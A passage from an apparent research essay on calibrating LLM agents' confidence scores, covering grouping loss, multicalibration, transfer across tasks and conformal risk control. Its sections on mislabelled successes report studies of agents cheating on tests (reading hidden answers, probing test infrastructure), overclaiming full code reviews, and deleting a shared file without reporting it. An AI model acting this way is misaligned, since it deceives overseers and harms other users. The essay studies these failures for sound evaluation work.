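Before training, token entropy was a better predictor than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments. Training made the model much more certain of its wording, reducing average entropy to about a sixth. After training, the model tended to be most certain on steps from failed runs in TextWorld and WebShop.

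Ordinary reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO training narrowed the gap between the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to its correct and incorrect responses. After training an agent, a developer should therefore refit any calibrator that uses token probabilities, such as HTC, on new runs. Refitting could reverse the direction of the entropy signal, but the reversed signal alone would give AUROCs of only 0.60 in TextWorld and 0.57 in WebShop.

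## The view that good calibration can hide failures

In the ethical statement of their paper on HTC, Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse an effective calibrator to create "a false sense of security" in an agent whose flaws the calibrator's features don't capture. They don't develop this warning beyond one sentence. The argument also holds without misuse, and it applies equally to an agent trained to state its own confidence.

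HTC's score depends only on the 48 features, so two runs with the same features get the same score. Calibration only requires each score to match the overall success rate of the runs that receive it. If one kind of run fails far more often than the rest and the features don't distinguish it, the score can be right on average but badly wrong for that kind of run.

Suppose the analyst's agent has completed 1,000 runs with a score of 0.9. In 900 of them nothing unusual happened, and 882 (98%) succeeded. In the other 100, a financial database returned last year's figure under this year's label, and the agent succeeded in only 18, when it happened to check a second source. In total, 900 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, so the score is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, even though the agent failed in 82% of the runs with the false figure.

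If a check costs $20 and a missed error costs $100, as before, the analyst sends all 1,000 figures unchecked and loses $10,000. Someone who could tell the two kinds of run apart would check only the 100 runs with the false figure, for $2,000. The 18 errors among the other 900 would cost another $1,800, bringing the total to $3,800.

Calibration limits how large a failing group can be. If a score *p* is perfectly calibrated, a share 1 − *p* of the runs with that score fail. A group that makes up a share *g* of those runs can therefore have a failure rate of at most (1 − *p*)/*g*. At a score of 0.9, a group that makes up a tenth of the runs could always fail, but one that makes up a fifth could fail at most half the time. At 0.99, a group that always fails could make up at most one run in a hundred. A group with a high failure rate must therefore be small when the score is high, but small groups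 are the hardest to find in a few hundred labelled runs.

### Grouping loss and multicalibration

Meelis Kull and Peter Flach named this kind of error in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (2015). They split the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the calibration error in Murphy's split. Each run also has its own chance of success, given all the information that exists about it. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between that chance and the success rate of all runs with the same score. Irreducible loss is what remains because even a run's own chance of success doesn't settle its outcome.

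In the example, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is

0.9 × (0.98 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.18 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.058

The irreducible loss is 0.032, which brings the Brier score to 0.09. Nearly two thirds of the Brier score is grouping loss, which a confidence score based on more information could remove. But if all 1,000 runs had had a 90% chance of success, the Brier score would also be 0.09, with no grouping loss. Murphy's split can't distinguish these two cases, because it uses only the confidence scores and the outcomes, which are the same in both.

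Estimating the grouping loss requires more information about each run. In *Beyond Calibration* (2023), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux take examples with similar scores, divide them by their inputs and compare the groups' success rates. Any real difference is evidence of grouping loss. They found it in modern image and text classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data. Their estimate is only a lower bound, because the comparison can't detect differences that the inputs don't record.

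Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Multicalibration* (2018). They were concerned with fairness, since a score can be calibrated for a whole population and still be wrong for a minority within it. Their standard requires calibration within every group *G* of a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap:

Pr(*y* = 1 | *c* = *p*, run in *G*) ≈ *p*

They also give a procedure for achieving it. It finds a group and a score level where the score and the success rate differ by more than a set tolerance, shifts the score for those cases to close the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the mean squared error, so the procedure has to end.

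Applied to the example with the group "runs that used the faulty database", it would lower the scores of the 100 bad runs from 0.9 to 0.18 and raise the others to 0.98. This works only if the record includes which database the agent used and someone has added that group to the collection.

### Errors the agent makes with confidence

HTC's features describe the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and the structure of the run. A false figure from a database may not affect either. The agent copies the figure into its code and reports the result, with the same confidence at each step as if the figure were right. If the agent had opened the wrong report and noticed that the numbers looked odd, its confidence might have dropped, and HTC could have detected the drop. HTC has much less evidence of an error when the agent doesn't notice it.

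The closest thing to a direct test comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, before answering them. They then compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

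consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if the model assigns all the options equal probability and 1 if it assigns all the probability to one option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. But whether confidence matched accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how familiar the questions were. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were new, the correlation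 was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on the other subjects, confidence also matched consistency more closely than accuracy.

A correlation of 0.81 is still high, so the trained confidence remained useful on new topics. Its largest errors were on the medical questions where the model reliably chose the same incorrect option. The true accuracy on those questions was close to zero, but the predicted accuracy was often high. The predictions never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing, although many questions had a lower accuracy than that. Questions the model nearly always got right could therefore have similar scores to questions it nearly always got wrong, like the two kinds of run in the worked example.

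Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model would reveal the error. Their predictor read the model's internal activations, so calibrators like the one Mammen and colleagues built for agents may have the same problem. The experiment directly tested a trained confidence score, but not an agent's. The models answered without reasoning or tools, whereas an agent can look up a fact it misremembers. Yax and colleagues also measured mainly correlation, so the experiment doesn't show how large a failing group a well-calibrated score can hide.

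Counting agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 100 trivia questions, then answer each one three more times. One model made nine errors and the other eight. In six of these 17 cases, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer, so an agreement score would have been at its maximum. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. One score may therefore flag an error that another misses, although 17 errors on trivia questions are too few to show how often this happens.

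### Failures that pass the check

A calibrator learns to predict the success label. If a bad run is labeled a success, even a perfectly calibrated score will count it as one.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the code to the wrong copy of the project, so the changes never reached the request they were meant for. If the success label comes from the tests, this run counts as a success, and a high score from a calibrator is correct.

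The agent can also pass the check by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which the agent proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text. Under the ordinary instructions, the agents passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. They cheated in the remaining passes, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the hidden text from the test's files. A score calibrated against the automatic check would average 0.415 and overstate the honest success rate by about 15 percentage points.

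Better features can make this problem worse. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time and cheating attempts pass 90%. A calibrator whose features distinguish the two will learn to give cheating attempts a score of 0.9. Its Brier score and AUROC will be better than those of a calibrator whose features don't, but the analyst will be more likely to accept cheating attempts unchecked.

How much this matters depends on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%),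 but not by enough to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

The rate of cheating also depends on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. These three studies show that cheating is common enough to distort success labels, but none of them gave the runs a confidence score, so they don't show how any particular calibrator would handle it.

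A label can also be correct about the task but omit what the agent did along the way. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would count this as a success. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. A score for task success isn't designed to predict such harm, so the harm needs a separate measure.

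The agent's final report can mislead whoever assigns the label. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems. Every set of files was small enough for the model to read in full. They counted a file as opened if a tool result contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. All 12 models produced misleading reports in more than half of their incomplete runs.

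Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files before the agents started. The table shows how often the agents failed to report them.

| Run and final report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Incomplete, and the report did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Incomplete, but the report claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

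Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects even more often, but they at least warned the reader.

Suppose a person or a second model labels 1,000 such reviews after seeing only the final reports. If 600 are sound, 300 are incomplete but look sound, and 100 are plainly bad, the labeller will mark 900 as successes. A constant confidence score of 0.9 would then be perfectly calibrated against the labels, even though only 60% of the reviews are sound. Labelling the reviews by which planted defects they report would help only partly, because agents that falsely claimed a full review still reported 42% of those defects.

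Smyth and colleagues didn't test a confidence score either. They designed their jobs to demand thorough reading, and they warn against applying the rates to agents in general. The risk is much smaller for the analyst's questions, where the label can come from comparing one figure with a known answer.

### Disasters too rare to change an average

ECE and the Brier score give every run the same weight, so a catastrophic failure counts no more than a wrong digit. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a score of 0.9. Of these, 900 succeed, 99 fail harmlessly, and one deletes a client's records. Now suppose a better calibrator gives the disastrous run a score of 0 and leaves the others at 0.9.

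| Measure | All runs scored 0.9 | Disastrous run scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0892 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.505 |

The better calibrator has prevented the failure that matters most, but the usual measures hardly change. The ECE gets slightly worse, because the other 999 runs still have a score of 0.9 but succeed 90.09% of the time. No test of normal size could detect differences this small. But if the deletion costs $1 million, it adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each run, about a hundred times as much as the ordinary errors add.

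A calibrator also can't learn to recognize a disaster that its data don't contain. If one run in 1,000 ends in disaster, a set of 400 labelled runs has a 67% chance of containing none. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that frontier models can take some actions with very low probability, and that standard calibration measures won't show this. An agent that did something harmful once in 10,000 runs would have a 95% chance of getting through a 500-run test without doing it.

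Some evidence suggests that severe failures occur in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. These are users' own unverified accounts, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so the collection can't show how rare such failures are. The collection also doesn't test a calibrator, but no experiment is needed to show the weakness of the averages, which follows from their formulas.

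### Replies to the argument

One reply is that an agent without a confidence score fails on the same runs. In the worked example, an analyst who knew only that the agent succeeds 90% of the time would also send everything unchecked and lose the same $10,000. An analyst who would otherwise have checked everything, at a cost of $20,000, saves $10,000 by trusting the score, even after paying for the 82 hidden failures. This reply is a good one because, if every error costs the same and the analyst has no other information, the decision requires only the average success rate, which a calibrated score supplies.

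However, errors rarely all cost the same. If each error from the faulty database cost $1,000, the 82 hidden failures and 18 ordinary ones would cost $83,800, and checking everything would be much cheaper. The failures may also be concentrated, for example if all the false figures end up in one client's report. The reply also depends on the score not making people check less than they should, which is a matter of how people behave rather than of calibration.

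Another reply is that once developers have identified a subgroup, they can often audit it with little work. A random sample of 400 labelled runs from the example would contain about 40 with the false figure. If 18% of those 40 runs succeeded, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, small enough to rule out a success rate of 90%. Auditing for cheating also looks feasible. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at recognizing clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, while additional hidden tests helped little.

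It is hard to know which subgroups to name, and searching through all of them quickly produces false alarms. If a group contains four runs and each has a 90% chance of success, three or more of them will fail about 0.4% of the time. That many failures would be convincing evidence of miscalibration in a group chosen in advance, but a search through 1,000 such groups would turn up about four of them by chance. The groups may also change once developers act on them. When Kouremetis told the agents in increasingly strict terms not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so an audit limited to web searches would have missed more of it.

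The third option is to add features that separate the groups. Zhang and colleagues' theory supports this, since more information can't make the best possible rule worse. Suppose the calibrator gets a new feature that flags a figure when its date doesn't match the date of the document. The flag appears in 60% of the runs with the false figure and 5% of the ordinary ones, and within each kind it has no further connection with success. Recalibrating gives these scores:

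| Runs | Ordinary | With the false figure | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 60 | 0.52 |
| Not flagged | 855 | 40 | 0.94 |

The analyst now checks the 105 flagged figures for $2,100 and loses about $5,000 on errors among the rest, so the total cost falls from $10,000 to about $7,100. But the feature misses 40 runs with the false figure. These runs still fail 82% of the time, and their score has risen from 0.9 to 0.94, so the new score is more misleading for them even though it is better on average.

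Some useful features would be easy to record, such as the share of files opened, which HTC's counts of steps and tokens don't include. In the file reviews, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The share of files opened would still be an incomplete measure of what an agent had read, because 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

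New features also can't correct a faulty label or help a calibrator account for a disaster that never occurred in its data. Even for ordinary failures, the scores stay right on average only while the mix of runs stays the same. If the faulty database supplied 30% of the figures instead of 10%, the success rate of runs with the original score of 0.9 would fall to 74%.

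## Whether calibration survives a change of task or agent

A ready-made calibrator is useful only if its scores stay calibrated on runs it wasn't fitted to. Suppose the analyst downloads one fitted on trivia questions and attaches it to an agent that reads annual reports. If its scores are still calibrated, the analyst can rely on them from the first day. Otherwise the analyst has to label runs before relying on the scores, and again whenever the questions or the model change. Training the agent doesn't avoid this problem, since Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy less closely on subjects outside the training data.

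### How a change in the success rate breaks a calibrated score

A score can lose its calibration because fewer runs succeed, even if successful runs and failed runs each look exactly as they did before. Suppose a calibrator gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and is perfectly calibrated on 900 runs, of which 80% succeed. It gives 0.9 to three quarters of the successful runs and one third of the failed ones. The analyst then gives the agent harder questions, and it succeeds on 40% of them.

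| Score | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 runs, 90% succeed | 450 runs, 60% succeed |
| 0.6 | 300 runs, 60% succeed | 450 runs, 20% succeed |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.35, while the AUROC stays at 0.71. At $100 per missed error, the analyst loses $18,000 by sending the 450 figures scored 0.9 without checking them, which would have cost $9,000.

If the analyst knows the new success rate, the repair is simple:

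new odds = old odds × (odds of success on the new questions / odds of success on the old ones)

The odds of success have fallen from 4:1 to 2:3, so the formula divides each score's odds by six. A score of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.6 (odds of 1.5), and 0.6 becomes 0.2, which are the correct rates. The formula assumes that only the overall success rate has changed.

### HTC's transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table shows the ECE, Brier score and AUROC of HTC-Reduced with GPT-4.1, along with the success rates estimated earlier.

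| Fitted on → used on | Success rates | Transferred calibrator | Calibrator fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 80% → 72% | 0.070 / 0.183 / 0.73 | 0.082 / 0.183 / 0.73 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 80% → 84% | 0.064 / 0.135 / 0.68 | 0.055 / 0.136 / 0.66 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 80% → 40% | 0.304 / 0.330 / 0.63 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 85% → 84% | 0.028 / 0.131 / 0.69 | 0.055 / 0.136 / 0.66 |
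| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 85% → 90% | 0.081 / 0.083 / 0.79 | 0.048 / 0.070 / 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 85% → 10% | 0.504 / 0.349 / 0.64 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.64 |

On HotpotQA, the transferred calibrator has a slightly better ECE than the one fitted there, but their Brier scores are equal, so transfer seems to have done no harm. On HLE, the transferred calibrator ranks runs as well as the local one, but its scores are off by 50 percentage points on average. Its average score there must be about 0.6, which means its scores fell by only about 25 points on the harder questions, while the success rate fell by 75 points.

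So the HLE failure is almost entirely due to scores that are too high on average. Lowering every score by 0.5 would cut the Brier score from 0.349 to about 0.095, close to the local calibrator's 0.090. GPQA is worse because the ranking also got worse. Correcting the average there would bring the Brier score only to about 0.24, the same as using one constant score, while the local calibrator reaches 0.21.

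Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfers to different reasoning patterns. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, HLE is open-ended, and StrategyQA, like MMLU-Pro, has short answers. A simpler explanation is the difference in success rates. MATH500 is also open-ended, but its success rate is close to MMLU-Pro's, and the transfer to it was tolerable.

Zhang and colleagues tested all 56 transfers between their eight benchmarks and found better calibration when the two benchmarks had similar estimated success rates. In the 22 transfers where these rates differ by less than 20 points, the average expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12. In the other 34, where they differ by 30 points or more, it is 0.32. Only 12 of the 56 transfers have an ECE below 0.10, and none involves HLE, GPQA or GAIA, the benchmarks where the agent usually fails. With GPT-4o, seven transfers have an ECE below 0.10, and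 in each of them the two success rates are within about six points of each other.

However, the success rate can't be the whole explanation. The transfer from SimpleQA to MATH500 had an ECE of 0.08 with GPT-4.1 and 0.48 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o succeeded on roughly 79% of MATH500, so its scores could have been at most about 21 points too high, and an ECE of 0.48 means they must have been far too low. The calibrator gave lower scores on questions that were easier for the agent, apparently because something about mathematical text resembled failure on trivia. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with reasoning models. A calibrator built on token probabilities did well on the dataset it was fitted to, but did worse than the raw probabilities when it was transferred from one mathematics dataset to another.

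### The General Agent Calibrator

One way to prepare a calibrator for unfamiliar tasks is to fit it on many kinds of task at once. Zhang and colleagues fitted their General Agent Calibrator (GAC) on pooled runs from seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA.

| Calibrator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step token probability, uncorrected | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC transferred from factual questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
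| HTC transferred from reasoning problems | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| HTC-Reduced fitted on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| GAC, reduced version | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The GAC has the best ECE on GAIA, even though it was trained on no GAIA runs. It also handles the change in difficulty fairly well. The agent succeeded on about 66% of the pooled runs and 40% of GAIA, so a constant confidence of 0.66 would have given a Brier score of about 0.31 on GAIA.

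Its lead over the local calibrator in ECE is less certain. The local calibrator has a better Brier score and AUROC, even though it was trained only on GAIA's few runs. If Zhang and colleagues computed the local calibrator's ECE on 33 runs at a time, as their cross-validation suggests, chance could explain the whole difference in ECE.

Zhang and colleagues call the GAC a "plug-and-play reliability layer". The software can attach to any agent that releases token probabilities, but it may not be calibrated when first attached. The evidence comes from a single held-out benchmark whose success rate lies well inside the range of the other seven, and the GAC's Brier score there is no better than that of a constant prediction of 0.40. An analyst could find that constant by labelling a few dozen runs. The GAC is a good starting point for someone with no labels, but the single-benchmark transfers show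 that such a starting point can be far off.

### Moving to an unseen agent

HTC's transfer tests change the task but keep the same model, while research on early outcome prediction changes the agent. The predictors in this research are external models that read an unfinished run and estimate whether it will succeed, so that a developer can stop a run that is likely to fail and save the cost of the remaining steps.

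Changing an agent's scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, can hurt the accuracy of confident predictions more than changing the model. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier to recognize runs heading for success and another for runs heading for failure, using the agent's actions, the text of the run and, where available, the reference solution. They corrected both with Platt scaling and tested them on agents missing from the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, success predictions with confidence above 0.85 were right 91% of the time. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, they were right 82% of the time for an unseen model but only 69% for an unseen scaffold. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the scaffold's control over the order and rhythm of a run, which their features measure.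 Failure predictions held up better, at 88% for an unseen model and 92% for an unseen scaffold.

YanZe Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* examines whether such averages hide large errors for particular agents. It applies a version of the same predictor, without the reference solutions, to 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The predictor called a run a success or a failure only if its confidence reached 0.95. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Cao trained a predictor on the other eight and compared its overconfidence on the two unseen models, after correcting for their success rates. The typical difference was 1.8 percentage points for success calls and 3.9 for failure calls, both below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a broad problem.

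Two errors were larger and persisted regardless of which other models the predictor had learned from. Predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed were overconfident by about 14 points, and predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail were overconfident by about 11. Before the correction for success rates, the 235 predictions of success for GPT-5 mini had an average confidence of 97% and were right 78% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.975 increased the GPT-5 mini error from about 14 points to 17, so a user who doubted a score would gain nothing by demanding a higher one in this case.

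Cao picked out these two errors from 20 combinations of model and type of call, and the checks on them reuse the same runs, so a second benchmark, TerminalBench, was a more demanding test. Its results on the two errors were mostly inconclusive. The predictor made no success calls on GPT-5 mini, and its 45 failure calls on Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 6 points, with an interval from −11 to 26. Across the 27 models with enough failure calls, all using one scaffold, the median error was 1 point. The audit suggests that calibration usually survives a change of model when the task and scaffold stay the same, but a user can't assume that it will for a particular new model.

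*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) also found that a new model hurts the predictor less than a new kind of task. The predictor turns each action and observation into a list of numbers and learns to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart. For a new task, it needs a few labelled runs, such as four successes and four failures, and compares each further run with the average of each group. On tasks outside the training set, its AUROC was about 0.86 for models whose runs it had trained on, 0.84 for an unseen model after training on two others, and 0.80 after training on one. On an unseen benchmark, it did no better than an untrained version.

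Gill and colleagues mainly report ranking, but their stopping tests give some idea of calibration. On new tasks from benchmarks the predictor had trained on, calls with at least 90% confidence were right 84% of the time on Tau2-Bench and 90% on BFCLv3, a set of tool-calling tasks. On AgentClinic, a simulation of medical consultations, accuracy was near chance even at high confidence thresholds. The predictor made fewer confident calls there, but a quarter of runs still passed the 80% confidence threshold.

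### Refitting on a few local labels

The obvious remedy is to label some runs of the new task and refit the correction. The most direct test used LLM judges, which are language models that estimate whether another model's answer is correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) moved corrections between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summarization and coding. The table covers 448 transfers with eight small judges. The Brier score averaged 0.41 before correction, and a transfer counts as harmful if the correction made the score worse.

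| Correction | Labels from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from the old task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Base-rate correction from unlabelled answers | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

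Recalibrating with 16 labels from the new task worked best, even when the judges scored answers from a different model. The gain over a temperature fitted on another task was small, probably because these judges were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence helped. With four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task made calibration worse on average, while 16 labels from the new task still improved it. The scores remained poorly calibrated even after the best correction, with an ECE of 0.25.

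More labels help little when the correction fits only one number, such as a temperature. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) fitted a temperature to a commercial model that sorts messages into categories. Fitting it on 50 labels cut the ECE from 0.092 to 0.059, and fitting it on 400 cut the ECE to 0.058. The model gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero in 6% of messages, and changing the temperature leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

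For agents, the choice of correction matters more than these tests suggest. Temperature scaling could not have repaired the transfer from MMLU-Pro to HLE, because it never moves a score across 0.5. That repair requires Platt scaling or the odds formula. Fifty labelled runs are enough to estimate a 10% success rate to within about 8 percentage points, which is crude but far better than an error of 50. For the analyst, fifty checks cost $1,000 and also yield fifty verified figures. Refitting assumes that the labelled runs resemble later ones, so it has to be repeated after the next change of task or agent. Cao tested no remedy, and Zhang and colleagues leave light refitting of the GAC to future work, so it is still unknown how much starting with a borrowed agent calibrator would reduce the number of labels needed.

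### Correcting for the base rate without labels

If only the success rate has changed, one can estimate the new rate without labels. One starts with the old rate, corrects the scores with the odds formula, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Afrin and Shihab confirmed that this improves scores when they changed only the success rate. On real changes of task, it was the only method in their comparison that made scores worse on average, because the scores of correct and incorrect answers had changed too.

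Knowing the true success rate doesn't guarantee well-calibrated scores either. When Cao corrected each model's scores with its actual success rate, the average overconfidence of failure calls fell from 10.6 to 4.2 points. But nearly all of that drop comes from Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs all count as successes, so all 25 failure calls on it were wrong. Without this model, the average is 4.2 points even before correction. For GPT-5 mini, the error of the success calls fell only from 19 to 14 points.

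Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled runs alone. If all runs of a new task look identical, nothing in the records distinguishes a 25% success rate from a 75% one. Any method must give the same score in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how the new task relates to the old one.

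One such assumption is that runs with the same inputs have the same chance of success on both tasks. A developer can then give more weight to old runs that resemble the new ones. This requires the old and new runs to overlap, and in Afrin and Shihab's data they barely did. A simple classifier could distinguish old questions from new ones almost perfectly, and the weighting changed nothing.

### Conformal prediction

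Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a guarantee about how often a method errs. In its basic form, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. A variant called conformal risk control suits the analyst better because it sets a threshold for accepting runs. Suppose the analyst wants at most 5% of all runs to be both accepted and wrong, and has *n* labelled runs. The threshold is the lowest one for which

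(wrong runs accepted + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 199 labelled runs, it may let through nine wrong figures. The score doesn't need to be calibrated, and a bad score only means the analyst accepts fewer runs.

The guarantee requires the labelled runs and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A change of task violates this condition. In the example with two scores, accepting everything scored 0.9 lets through wrong figures in 7% of runs on the old questions and 20% on the new ones. The guarantee is also an average over all runs, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out, so it can hold while one group of runs keeps failing.

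Calibration in language models can fail when the task changes or when a model sees other agents' answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a threshold set on MMLU-Pro to another multiple-choice test. For two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, it was so strict that it accepted no answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models on answers they gave alone, then showed them answers from other agents. When the others unanimously agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average still looked acceptable at 76%.

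As with calibrated step scores, a guarantee for each step doesn't carry over to the whole run. With 95% coverage at each of ten steps, the chance that all ten are covered could be as low as 50%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) defines coverage for the whole run and notes that a deployed agent can't observe it, because that would require the true label of every step. Treating each complete run as one example avoids the dependence between steps but gives no warning before the run ends.

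Several 2026 systems apply these methods to agents. *CORA* (2026) limits a phone-operating agent's rate of harmful actions to a budget the user sets. *CASEL* (2026) reports that a threshold for allowing single actions without review stayed within its limits in a controlled test, but that the assumption behind a risk budget for the whole run failed in practice. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds a drift score and an alarm for changes in an agent's tools and sources. The alarm tells the analyst when to collect new labels, but it can't restore the guarantee without them.

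### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would vary the model, the scaffold and the kind of task separately. Three models, three scaffolds and six kinds of task make 54 combinations. With 500 runs each, at the 30 cents per run in Sánchez's audit, the experiment would cost about $8,000 plus labelling. For each combination, researchers would fit a calibrator on runs with a different model, a different scaffold and a different kind of task, and compare it with an agent trained on those same tasks to state its confidence.

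The main baseline should be a constant score estimated from 50 local labels. If a borrowed calibrator has a better Brier score than this constant on most combinations, without using any local labels, the plug-and-play claim is right. If it beats the constant only after refitting on the same 50 labels, it is still useful, but as a way to save labels. Reporting the error for each combination, as Cao did, would show whether a few combinations do badly despite a good average.

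Researchers could separate the effect of the success rate from that of the task without any new runs. Zhang and colleagues' data should contain at least 100 successes and 100 failures from each of SimpleQA and GPQA. Researchers could fit HTC on 100 successes and 100 failures from SimpleQA and test it on the same mix from GPQA, so that the success rate is 50% in both sets. They could then compare its calibration error with that of a calibrator fitted on an equally balanced GPQA sample. Any extra error would have to come from other differences between the SimpleQA and GPQA runs.

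## Whether acting on the score makes an agent more reliable

A calibrator that scores a finished run doesn't change what the agent did. If the analyst's agent gets 80 of 100 figures right, it still has 80 right after HTC scores them. Teaching an agent to judge its own chances may not help either. Hathidara's training improved the agents' confidence scores but not their success rate. Any gain in reliability comes from acting on the score, such as by sending the result to a person, running the agent again or stepping in while it works. Stopping runs that are likely to fail, as the predictors tested on unseen agents do, saves money but completes no extra tasks.

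### The hand-over rule

Suppose a run succeeds with probability *p*, an undetected failure costs *L*, and a review costs *C* and always catches the failure. Accepting the run without review then costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so the agent should proceed alone only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *C*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *C* / *L*

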